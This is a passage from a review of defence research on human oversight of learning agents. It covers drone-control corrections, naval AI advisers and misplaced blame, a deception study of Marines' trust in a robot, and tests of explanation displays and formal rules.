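In the harder version, agents trained with policy corrections won more than 80% of their games after 1,000 practice episodes. Islam and colleagues say in one place that the unaided agent reached 80% after 3,500 episodes, and in another that it needed 5,000 or more to pass 80%. Corrections therefore cut the new agent's practice by a factor of three to five. This doesn't count the practice the first agent needed to become competent before anyone could correct it.

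The final results come mostly from the master's thesis *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment With Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, 2024). The trained agents' figures are averages over five training runs.

| Who controlled the drones in the harder version | Games won |
|---|---|
| A hand-written program | 53% |
| People directing all five drones | 64% |
| Agents trained without help | 74% |
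| Agents trained with 500 human demonstrations | 84% |
| Agents trained with 500 episodes by another trained agent | 86% |
| Agents trained with 500 policy corrections | 95% |
| People correcting trained drones during the game | No figure given |

The 74% is doubtful because Islam gives the same figure for the unaided agent in the easier version, and both figures conflict with his text, which puts that agent at about 90% in the easier version and 80% in the harder one. The advantage of corrections over the other kinds of help does not depend on this number. In Islam's tests, all five runs with corrections finished above every run with human demonstrations. Demonstrations made learning faster than no help, but the difference in final performance was not statistically significant.

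A trained agent did much of the flying in the corrected episodes, so part of the gain could have come from copying a competent pilot. But agents trained on the corrected episodes won about nine percentage points more often than agents trained on 500 episodes flown entirely by a trained agent. The difference was barely statistically significant.

The corrections probably helped because they showed the new agent more of the airspace. The corrected episodes covered 2,761 more distinct positions than the human demonstrations and 4,116 more than the trained agent's episodes. People directing the drones without the agent took long, indirect routes and spread the team over the map. The trained agent flew efficiently but lost about one game in ten in the easier version. When a person corrected the agent, the recordings contained both its efficient flying and the person's departures from its routes.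 Islam and colleagues did not test whether coverage itself caused the improvement, for example by giving agents varied but unhelpful routes.

People also found correction easier than full control. On NASA's standard workload questionnaire, they reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and they thought they had performed better. Physical demand did not differ significantly. But everyone did the full-control round first, so they had practised before they corrected anything. In the pilot study, people had needed time to get used to the interface. The questionnaire also required them to compare each round with the previous one, which suits the second round better than the first.

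Islam and colleagues found that agents trained on a mixture of human and machine control win more often than people or unaided agents. This does not establish their broader conclusion that people and agents together outperform either alone, because the only measure of performance under live mixed control is the participants' own rating. The published results do not show how often, if ever, a person rescued a trained drone that was about to lose or pulled it away from an interception it would have made.

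The workload is also lighter only relative to a hard job, directing five drones at once. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) study joint planning by people and drones. They describe handing over control as often inefficient and mentally demanding for non-experts, and want the drone to ask the person for information instead. Islam warns in his thesis of the opposite danger, that operators may pay less attention and rely too much on the drones if the drones usually cope.

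### Two advisers and one score

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a commander who cannot simply take over from a drone. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work. Each player commanded a carrier group with five aircraft and had to protect her own carrier while attacking the enemy's. Two learning agents advised her through a chat window. DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and OffenseAI how many to use for attack. Each agent based its recommendation only on information from its own region, not on the whole battle.

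A game lasted up to seven minutes, with one decision a minute. The player had 30 seconds to make each decision, and the fighting continued while she thought. Each of her aircraft could fly only once, for two minutes, while enemy aircraft stayed until she destroyed them. A player who launched all her aircraft when the first enemies appeared would have none left when more came. Timing mattered most in defence. The players who did best waited before sending defenders and then sent a few at a time, but DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived.

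Parakh and Feigh recruited 30 people and analysed the results of 26, excluding three who had played six identical games and one who had used the interface incorrectly. All 26 were video game players aged 18 to 39. After two practice games, each played six test games of low, medium or high difficulty, in one of two orders. The advisers were fully trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of bad advice from that of an easy opponent.

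Half the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score was the logarithm of the probability that the adviser's policy gave to the action it had picked. A badly trained policy can give a high probability to a bad action. But the questionnaire described confidence to players as how sure the AI was that its suggestion would lead to the best long-term outcome.

It is still unknown whether the scores helped. Parakh and Feigh combined the players who saw them with those who did not, and report no comparison of the two groups' results, decisions or trust in the advisers.

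### What players changed after losing

Players saw a final score based on the damage to the two carriers, with negative scores shown as zero. Parakh and Feigh counted a zero as a bad result and any positive score as a good one. They sorted each player's decisions into strategies, from risky ones that favoured attack to cautious ones that favoured defence, and checked what the player did in the next game.

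After a bad result, players who had used the riskiest strategy changed it more often than the most cautious players did, as did those who had followed DefenseAI's pattern of launching several defenders immediately. After a good result, the risk-takers were more likely to keep their strategy. Parakh and Feigh found that players moved further towards defence after heavy losses (final scores of −4 or below) than after large wins (+4 or above; p = 0.043). They found no reliable difference with thresholds of −1 and +1.

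Many players kept the same overall strategy but changed when they attacked, often switching from an early attack to a late one after a bad game. Parakh and Feigh consider this the wrong correction, because the timing of the defence had affected scores more. Players could have stopped sending their defenders too early instead. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, in which people blame a delayed result on a decision or an agent that had little to do with it.

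On this reading, they blamed OffenseAI, the adviser that recommended attacking early. That is an inference from what players did. A player who delayed her attack might have lost faith in OffenseAI, or might have trusted both advisers and wanted a reserve. After every game, players answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted each adviser and whether either had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but the published analysis leaves out their answers.

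The statistical evidence for the change in attack timing is weaker than it first appears. The main test used only 27 transitions from one game to the next, a number worked out from the published coefficients.

| Timing of attack in the earlier game | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

These counts seem to include players who kept their timing in the next game. If so, the test mainly shows that players tended to do badly when they attacked early and well when they attacked late, and it is little evidence of how often they switched. The players' repair would also look more reasonable, since the late attackers had done well in 10 of 12 games.

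The order of the games is another problem. Every hard game except the last was followed by an easier one, and every easy game was followed by a harder one. A player who changed her strategy after losing a hard game may have been reacting to the weaker enemy she now faced. She would also probably score better in the next game whatever she had changed, which could persuade her that a useless correction had worked.

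### A correction aimed at the wrong advice

Players in the naval game revised their own decisions, but nothing they did retrained the advisers. An example with invented numbers shows what could happen if the players' actions did retrain them.

In the first minute, two enemy aircraft appear. DefenseAI recommends launching three defenders at once, and the commander agrees. A minute later she sends one aircraft to attack. By the fifth minute all four have finished flying, and she has one aircraft left when a larger enemy wave arrives. OffenseAI recommends using it to attack. She agrees, the wave damages her carrier, and she loses. The early launch caused the loss because it used up the aircraft she needed later, but she remembers sending away her last defender instead.

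Suppose she can now rate one recommendation as −1, and the software moves that recommendation's score halfway towards her rating. Each adviser recommends its higher-scoring option.

| Option | Score before | Score if she blames the last advice | Score if she blames the early launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseAI: launch three defenders at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| DefenseAI: launch one defender | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
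| OffenseAI: attack with the last aircraft | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| OffenseAI: keep the last aircraft back | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If she blames the last advice, DefenseAI will launch three defenders again in the next game. Her last aircraft will stay at home and meet the wave alone, so she will probably lose again and do less damage to the enemy carrier. If she blames the early launch, DefenseAI will send one defender at the start, and she will have three aircraft left in the fifth minute.

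The software did exactly what she asked in both cases. A live-feedback algorithm like Deep TAMER would not have helped her either, because it matches a rating only to actions from the previous four seconds, and the launch happened minutes before the result.

### When a person can find the error

The two studies suggest that people's corrections help when they can see an error as it happens, and go wrong when the result comes late and several agents have contributed to it. At the airport, the operator could see on the screen when a drone turned away from the intruder. By selecting the drone and clicking on a point, she recorded which drone she meant, when it went wrong and where it should have gone, which took care of much of the credit assignment. The naval commander received up to 14 recommendations in a game, and the final score reflected all of them. She could see the damage increase during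 play, but the launch that had left her short of aircraft might have happened several minutes earlier.

There are other explanations for the difference. Islam and colleagues stored human demonstrations and corrections only from games that ended in a win, which probably removed many bad corrections from the training data. Their results show that corrections from successful games are useful, but not how often people corrected the right thing. The naval study looked for mistakes in how players responded to bad games. An airport operator who lost because she had moved the wrong drone might have been just as confused about the cause.

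The tasks differed too. The airport operators corrected a movement, with only one intruder and perfect communication between the drones. The naval players divided a limited supply of aircraft between two needs, which would be harder even if they learned the result of each decision immediately. Participants in both studies were small groups of civilians, mostly young and familiar with games. Trained officers might be better at tracing a loss to committing reserves too early, because staff exercises could teach them to look for that mistake. They would also have to deal with more agents and more enemies than these participants did.

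Parakh and Feigh also acknowledge that it was hard to tell which decisions were wrong. They identified the best strategy from the scores in their own games and did not prove that it was optimal. They also judged players against a sequence of recommendations that the advisers had produced without a person involved. Once a player departed from that sequence, the battle and the advice changed, so some players never faced the choices the study judged them on.

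Despite these doubts, the naval game reveals a gap in the provisional definition of minimal workable insight. A commander could predict what both advisers would recommend, notice when the battle had become unusual and know exactly what her rating would change, and still rate the wrong recommendation. She also needs to trace a bad result to the agent and the decision that caused it. If she cannot do that herself, the system has to help her, and Parakh and Feigh suggest displays that show how much each decision contributed. Without that help, a commander who has just lost has good reason to review the whole game before she corrects either adviser.

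## Marines who believed they had trained their robot

People in the two simulated battles did not train the agents. Yurkovich and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed that a Marine train the robot she later sends into a building. They expected Marines to trust such a robot more than a ready-made one. In February 2020 they tested this on 40 infantrymen, using a robot that could not learn.

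### Why Marines might leave robots unused

The study grew out of a master's thesis by Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine major and former operations officer of an infantry battalion. He argued that Marines will mistrust a machine and leave it unused if they can neither understand its software nor train with it daily. Learning agents are hard to understand, and life on base makes daily training unlikely. He roughly estimated that a battalion between deployments spends 80 days a year in the field. Because robots are costly and need maintenance, he expected them to be parked for much of the remaining time, as the battalion's trucks are. A game would let Marines practise anyway. If the game also trained the robot's agent, they could load the trained agent into the robot before an exercise and already know how it tends to behave.

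Government Executive's *Soldiers Don't Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* linked the proposal to a survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which the defence news site C4ISRNET dates to 2019. Most respondents were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. The benefits that persuaded them most were safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and friendly forces. The survey is evidence of reluctance, but it does not show that training a robot would reduce it, because a cadet might object to an armed robot precisely because they understand it well.

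The case for practice rests on a model of trust by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who adapted earlier work by John Lee and Katrina See. Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. Sheridan treats trust as a mental model that the person keeps adjusting. He compares the process to a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track things such as an aircraft's position from imperfect readings. In its simplest form, the filter corrects each prediction by part of its error:

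new expectation = old expectation + K × (what happened − old expectation)

K is a number between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the old expectation was uncertain or the new observation is reliable. Suppose a soldier expects her robot to pause at nine doorways out of ten but sees it pause at only five. If K is 0.5, she now expects it to pause at seven. Her trust is calibrated when her expectation matches what the robot does. If she expects too much of it, she will give it jobs it cannot do, and if she expects too little, she will leave it in storage.

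Sheridan's version also covers times when the operator cannot see the robot and has to rely on what she last expected of it. The longer she is content to go without checking, the more she appears to trust it. Yurkovich and colleagues therefore counted how often their Marines looked at the robot.

### A live search with a hidden driver

The participants, all men, ranged from lance corporal to sergeant. Nearly all were in the last week of an advanced infantry course at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Yurkovich and colleagues had planned to test 50, but lost two days to winter weather and the course schedule.

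Each Marine first took a counting test, in which red blocks appeared on a screen and he typed how many he had seen. The test stood in for the other work a squad leader does while a robot scouts, such as coordinating with neighbouring units. He then drove a virtual copy of the robot through 38 exercises in a game, moving along hallways, entering and searching rooms, dealing with suspicious objects and crossing courtyards.

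Both groups did the same exercises, but the researchers explained them differently. They told 19 Marines that the robot was learning from the way they drove it, and an on-screen diagram of a neural network changed after each exercise. The other 21 did the exercises to learn what the robot could do, and heard that its autonomous mode was the best in the Silicon Valley industry. Everyone then chose between autonomous mode and remote control for a live search of a courtyard and a building.

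The autonomous mode and the remote control were fake, and a hidden researcher drove the robot in both groups. If a Marine asked for remote control, the researchers pretended the controller was broken and asked him to use autonomous mode instead.

In the training group, the hidden driver had sat in the room during the game and noted four of the Marine's habits:

- whether he crossed the courtyard fast or slowly
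- whether he inspected a box
- whether he peeked into rooms before entering
- whether he searched around the edge of a room or went straight to the door

After a fake file transfer, the driver copied those habits with the real robot. For the other group, he followed the same script every time.

The Marine repeated the counting test while the robot searched. A second screen showed the robot's camera feed, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where he looked. Afterwards he completed a 12-question trust survey, and the researchers explained the deception and asked again for his consent.

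| Measure | Marines told they had trained the robot | Marines told it came off the shelf | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 | .167 |
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 | .75 |
| Average glances at the robot's camera feed | 37.2 | 36.6 | .82 |
| Average time in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds | .029 |

Only the difference in playing time was statistically significant. The training group spent about four minutes longer on the same exercises, which suggests that they took teaching seriously. The published effect size for this difference, 3.0, is much too large because the calculation treats standard errors as standard deviations. Some playing times must also be missing, since the test has too few degrees of freedom to include all 40 Marines.

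Yurkovich and colleagues see a possible trend in the choice of autonomous mode. If the true difference is as large as the one they observed, a study would need more than 70 Marines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so even the planned 50 participants would have been too few.

The trust scores are more informative. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 0.7 points less trust in the training group to about 0.3 points more, so a large benefit from believing that one had trained the robot is unlikely in this setting. But the control group had heard its robot's software praised as the best in the industry, which may have raised their trust too and hidden a benefit in the training group.

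### Belief, trust and understanding

The experiment tested what happens when Marines believe they have trained an agent. Real training could have gone worse, because the hidden driver was unusually good at interpreting demonstrations. When he saw a Marine inspect a box, he understood that the Marine wanted boxes inspected. A learning algorithm might have inferred a different rule from the same demonstration, and the Marines never had to find or correct such a mistake.

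The Marines also had little chance to build the mental model that Sheridan describes. They drove the virtual robot themselves throughout the game, so they saw none of the agent's choices until the live search. By then they were busy counting blocks. Yurkovich and colleagues had recognised that the Marines needed a playback of the agent's behaviour after the game, but lacked the resources to provide one.

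This makes the glances hard to interpret. A Marine might look at the screen because he distrusts the robot, or to see whether it has learned what he taught it. Yurkovich and colleagues acknowledge that both groups may have looked at the screen for the second kind of reason. Lee and See define trust as an attitude towards situations that involve uncertainty and vulnerability, but the Marines had little to lose if the robot missed something.

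Even a clear rise in trust would not have shown that the Marines understood the robot better. Two Marines can rate their trust at five out of seven though only one knows that the robot will skip a box near a wall. To measure understanding, the researchers could have shown each Marine an unfamiliar room, asked what the robot would do there and compared the answer with what the robot did.

### When helping to train an agent raises trust

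Yurkovich and colleagues were encouraged by work on software that directs unmanned vehicles to search an area. In *Dancing With Algorithms*, Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021) generated many varied neural networks, kept some and varied them again. People watched the resulting behaviours and helped choose which to develop further. They trusted and preferred these behaviours over those produced without human help, and could tell the two apart. The behaviours they helped choose performed nearly as well as the others. Recognising a behaviour is a modest form of insight, since it requires some knowledge of what the vehicle typically does.

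An earlier study, *Human interactive machine learning for trust in teams of autonomous robots* (Gutzwiller and Reeder, 2017), had found the opposite. People chose search plans made with human help more often but trusted them less. Yurkovich and colleagues point out that participants rated plans that somebody else had helped to make. If that explains the lower trust, it is a problem for an infantry squad. One Marine may train the robot, but the rest of the squad has to follow it into buildings, and someone else will have to supervise it if she is wounded.

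Yurkovich proposed a larger study, according to C4ISRNET, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with Marines and a robot that actually learns. The closest later test is Chi and Malle's (2024) *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*. They randomly assigned people to teach a virtual robot how to behave in a healthcare setting or only to supervise it. The experimenters controlled the robot's progress, taking it from frequent mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. Teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes than supervisors did, and trusted the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. Believing that they are teaching a robot can therefore raise people's trust in it, at least when they see it improve, which the Marines could not.

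Real training may have a similar effect. In *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024), about 350 people trained an agent to play Tetris using TAMER, the rating method on which the Army Research Laboratory built its own. On a five-point scale, people who would choose their own agent over a pre-trained one trusted it 1.24 points more than they had trusted AI in general beforehand. Among those who would choose the pre-trained agent, trust rose by 0.53 points. Trust gains rose with satisfaction but were unrelated to how well the agents played. The study had no group that worked with an agent they had not trained, so it cannot show that the training caused the gains.

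Dalangin and colleagues had fixed most of the agent's knowledge in advance so that its performance would vary little whatever an ordinary user did. This made a link between trust and performance harder to find. They recommend such "pre-cooked" agents as a way to build trust without letting users make the software worse. But a soldier might become attached to such an agent after 20 minutes of training that barely changed it, and she would learn little about what her corrections do.

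The IKEA effect is the tendency to value something more because one helped to build it. Gutzwiller and Reeder suggested that it might keep useful machines from going unused, but it does not reliably increase trust. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023) reviews a study in which customising a chatbot had no direct effect on trust. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found no significant effect for customisable decision aids either. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that, on tasks with objectively correct answers, people who gave the system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Perhaps correcting a system draws attention to its mistakes.

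When participation does raise trust, it can raise it too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped design agents to represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel that their agents represented them well, but the agents' answers to a later survey only partly matched the participants' own. Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine". A Marine who trusted her robot too much in this way could send a fire team into a room that the robot had searched badly.

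General knowledge of AI may protect operators against automation bias better than attachment to one machine does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. In a study reported by Defense One (2026), West Point cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to show this bias. They also looked at the tool's confidence indicators more often. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their education. The study also used chatbots rather than robots.

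### A routine for an infantry battalion

Yurkovich and colleagues propose a training routine that goes well beyond their experiment. A robot would arrive like a new graduate of the School of Infantry, already able to avoid obstacles, detect threats and follow basic infantry techniques. Its Marine would then shape habits that do not involve lethal force, such as its speed, its place in the formation and how closely it passes obstacles. The shared baseline would help Marines understand one another's robots, as long as later training did not change it.

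A removable device, the "brain", would store the agent. The Marine would plug it into a game console for training and into a robot for exercises. The battalion would keep the hardware in a "RoboPool". The game would have three modes.

1. The Marine drives the virtual robot. She learns how fast it moves and what its cameras can see, but nothing about how its agent makes decisions.
2. She plays herself while another person plays the robot, and the software learns from the recording. She knows what the two of them demonstrated, but not what the agent inferred from it.
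3. She plays herself while the agent controls the robot, and she rewards or penalises its choices. She can now compare its behaviour with her expectations.

The first two modes could easily make her attached to the agent without helping her understand it, since they take time and effort but do not show her the agent acting alone. The third gives her the observations that Sheridan's model requires, although she would still need to know how the software uses her ratings.

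Between sessions, the software would keep training and produce several versions of the agent. She would watch each one perform, choose one to develop and discard the rest. Watching them could teach her more than any other part of the routine, but how much she learns depends on which rooms she sees. Solomon and colleagues' grid experiment showed that people often prefer a harmful update when they see it only in the situation they have just corrected. It would therefore help to show her unfamiliar rooms in which the versions behave differently.

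Before a mission, the battalion's intelligence section would use drone footage to build a virtual copy of the objective and add simulated enemies. The Marine and the agent would rehearse there together. She would see how the agent handles that particular building, as long as the simulation gives the agent the same information its real sensors would. Yurkovich and colleagues expect this match to be difficult to achieve. Even a doorway would have to register the same way in the simulation and on the real robot.

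After the mission she would review the robot's performance aloud, and the software would treat each comment as a positive or negative reward. This could mislead both her and the software. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a paper on how people teach robots, cites research showing that teachers often use feedback to communicate what they want rather than to reward what has happened. She might say "too fast" to tell the robot to slow down in the next building, but the software would only record a penalty for the last one. For missions that leave more time, Yurkovich and colleagues also propose a slower review in a three-dimensional replay on the console. She could point to the moment she means, and the software could show her which behaviour it had linked to her comment.

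The agent would record what it sensed and did in the field, but it would not change its behaviour without human approval. It could adopt a new behaviour only during a pause or rest period, after demonstrating it in the virtual environment. This rule would keep the Marine's mental model from going out of date during a search. It would also delay useful adaptation, which Yurkovich and colleagues consider essential in war. If the enemy began hiding explosives in a new kind of container, the robot would keep driving past them until the squad could stop, watch the new behaviour and approve it.

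## What explanations and transparency displays teach people

Yurkovich and colleagues asked the Marines in their experiment how much they trusted their robot, but not what it would do next. Other defence laboratories, and universities with defence funding, have shown people some of an agent's reasoning, then tested whether they could predict its next move, find its faults or reject its bad advice. The right display often helped, though seldom by much. In one Army experiment, a short explanation reduced complacency, but adding one more detail brought it back.

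### One attack, two displays

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two displays on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants each turn. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. Over 30,000 practice games, it learned to estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward it expects from each attack, and it always chooses the attack with the highest estimate.

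The agent's first decision was to attack the object in the second quadrant. It scored 21 points for damaging the object and 100 for destroying it. The score shows what the attack achieved, but not what the agent had expected from attacking or from its other options.

Reward decomposition supplies those expectations. The agent has a separate neural network for each of six types of reward, and adds their estimates together:

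Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Q₆(s,a)

The display shows each estimate as a bar. In an invented example, the agent is choosing between enemy forts in the second and fourth quadrants, and the two bars for towns and cities are zero.

| Expected future reward | Attack second quadrant | Attack fourth quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | +30 | +60 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | +110 | +40 |
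| Damage to friendly forts | −20 | −20 |
| Destruction of friendly forts | −25 | −25 |
| Total | +95 | +55 |

The agent attacks the second quadrant because 95 is more than 55. The bars show that it gave up some expected damage for a better chance of destroying a fort, but not what on the map led to the 110.

A saliency map is meant to show which features of the agent's input affect its output. The software changes one feature, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. It might remove a tank, turn an enemy into a friend or change an object's health by 30%. The more the output changes, the more brightly the display colours the object. If changing a fort's health moves the output from 110 to 140, but changing its size moves it only to 112, the fort is bright on the saliency map for health and dim on the one for size. An observer learns that health mattered, but not whether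 the output is higher for weak forts or strong ones.

Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp but a little misleading, because the network takes in the whole map at once and bright patches show which areas it is sensitive to. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. For example, an observer could guess from the bright fort that the agent seeks out weak targets, then weaken a different fort and see whether the agent switches to it.

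### Better descriptions, uneven predictions

Each participant saw the agent's moves with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. After 14 decisions, they described in writing how the agent chose its targets, and the researchers marked the answers against a list of concepts. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005), but people who saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars scored higher than people without them (p = .012). The evidence for a benefit from saliency maps was weaker (p = .086).

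Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. The agent predicted that it would lose points for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, as in the negative bars in the table. Its estimates still included losses from training, when it had sometimes attacked allies at random while exploring. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps.

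Some of the gain may reflect only shallow understanding. Mentioning a basic concept such as "the agent maximises its score" earned a quarter of the marks, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned that concept had seen reward bars. The bars show predicted scores, which makes that answer easy to give.

Participants also predicted each move before seeing it or its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier moves, as a soldier supervising a robot has to do. No group's predictions improved during the session, and the group that predicted best changed from one decision to the next.

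On four easy decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without any display were right, so an explanation could add little. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing among the four quadrants. At the fourth decision, for example, 77% wrongly expected it to attack a weak enemy tank that threatened a friend. On three other decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. One person without a display correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both displays tried to fit every map and bar into their answer. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for everyone else combined.

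The combination that produced the best descriptions therefore did not reliably produce the best predictions. An operator may be able to say that her robot prioritizes speed and avoids damage without knowing which of two doorways it will choose. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar limit for an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man. People predicted its moves no better with saliency maps that highlighted objects than with plain screenshots.

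Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who need more can ask for it, but that may not help much. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level was no better than setting it for them. This may be because people don't know which information they lack.

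### An Army review applied to an agent

The US Army devised the after-action review so that soldiers could discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Researchers at Oregon State, partly funded by DARPA, adapted it to review agents. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewers then compare what was supposed to happen with what happened, say why they think the agent acted as it did and note what they have learned. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions together.

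In early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said that the review helped them to organise their thoughts, but the studies did not show whether it made them better at finding faults. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a match in a version of StarCraft II and looked for problems in its reasoning.

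This agent considered 20 of its own moves and 10 replies to each, predicted the resulting battlefields, looked one step further and estimated who would win from there. Participants could inspect part of this tree of predictions, which contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only building for making them could produce just one per round. In another, the agent estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% if it bought one marine and 0.1% if it bought two.

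Everyone saw the same tree, predicted the agent's next move and described what it then did. The 33 people in the review group also had to say why they thought the agent had made that move and what they would change. They had to finish checking one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
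| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues say that people with the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Going by the shares in the table, they were about three times as likely.

The review gave people a method for using what was already on the screen, without adding information about the agent. Some of the failures that researchers blame on poor explanations may therefore come from leaving people to work out how to read the explanations. The review group also spent longer on the task, which may account for part of the gain. Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults in a two-hour session, although the researchers had exaggerated some faults to make them easier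 to see. Most of their reports matched no known fault. A trainer who turned every such report into a correction would often penalise sound reasoning.

The tree was also an accurate record of how this agent chose its moves. A robot controlled by a single neural network has no such record, so a Marine who reviews its mission can see what it did but not why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that plays the human's and the agent's views side by side and lets the human question a language model about them. If the agent kept chopping wood after the team had enough, the human could ask which phase of its plan it was in. The language model can answer because the agent follows a decision tree and the software supplies a log of events. If a neural network controlled the agent, the language model might give a plausible answer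 that nothing in the log supports.

### Rules that people can read but not check

Developers can also use formal logic, where every symbol has an exact meaning, to describe how an agent must behave. Researchers often call such descriptions interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. The three, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, ran their own test with Pentagon funding.

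STL stands for signal temporal logic, which attaches times to conditions. For the scouting robot, a rule might be

G[0,60] (not in the courtyard) ∧ F[0,60] (in room 3)

G means "always", F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". So the robot must stay out of the courtyard for 60 seconds and enter room 3 at least once during that time. If the soldier needs the robot to come back, the rule isn't enough, because a robot that stays in room 3 obeys it. She may miss this if she pictures the robot going in and returning, which the rule also allows.

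In the experiment, 62 people judged whether rules of this kind guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag on a small grid. They could answer that every plan obeying the rules would win, that no plan could obey them, or that a plan could obey them and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. The rules appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees.

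On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But the rules were valid in half of the cases, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approval. They usually judged valid rules correctly but usually misjudged rules that let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to look for a losing one. Participants were slightly more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, but the difference was too small to be of practical use in spotting mistakes. The 13 people familiar with formal methods, the field that uses such logic to verify systems, tended to score better, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

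The task was new to everyone, and practice in hunting for violations might have helped. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example runs beside the rules, or asking people to pick the valid set from several. But these rules were short and the opponents never moved, so an operator checking a real robot would have a harder job. The participants had an exact, complete statement of the constraints, and many still could not work out what it permitted. Full access to an agent's rules would not guarantee even that people could predict what the agent will do in ordinary conditions, the first ability in the provisional definition of minimal workable insight.

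### How much a convoy agent should explain

Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory have studied how much an agent should tell an operator who is busy with other work. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes the laboratory's model, which divides this information into three levels.

1. What the agent is trying to do: "Take the northern road."
2. Why: "There is dense fog on the main road."
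3. What it expects to happen, and how sure it is: "The convoy will probably arrive ten minutes late."

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model by having people command several kinds of unmanned vehicle with an agent's help. Other researchers tested it on infantry support and convoys. Barnes and colleagues summarise all three tests as successes in which greater transparency led operators to accept fewer bad plans and reject fewer good ones. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) also reports that performance rose with transparency and that people's trust became better calibrated.

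The convoy results were less clear-cut. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone travelling together. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as fog, traffic or a threat, and a commander sent messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared. When the convoy approached a marked area, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and its advice was right only 66% of the time. The participant had to accept or reject the advice while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions about the situation. Wright and colleagues treated accepting bad advice as the main sign of complacency, which here means following the agent without checking.

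Each experiment varied only how much RoboLeader explained its reason for recommending a detour, and neither compared the model's three levels. Each participant received no reason, the reason alone, or the reason and the time at which RoboLeader had obtained the information. In one experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the other, it also showed hazards on the detour.

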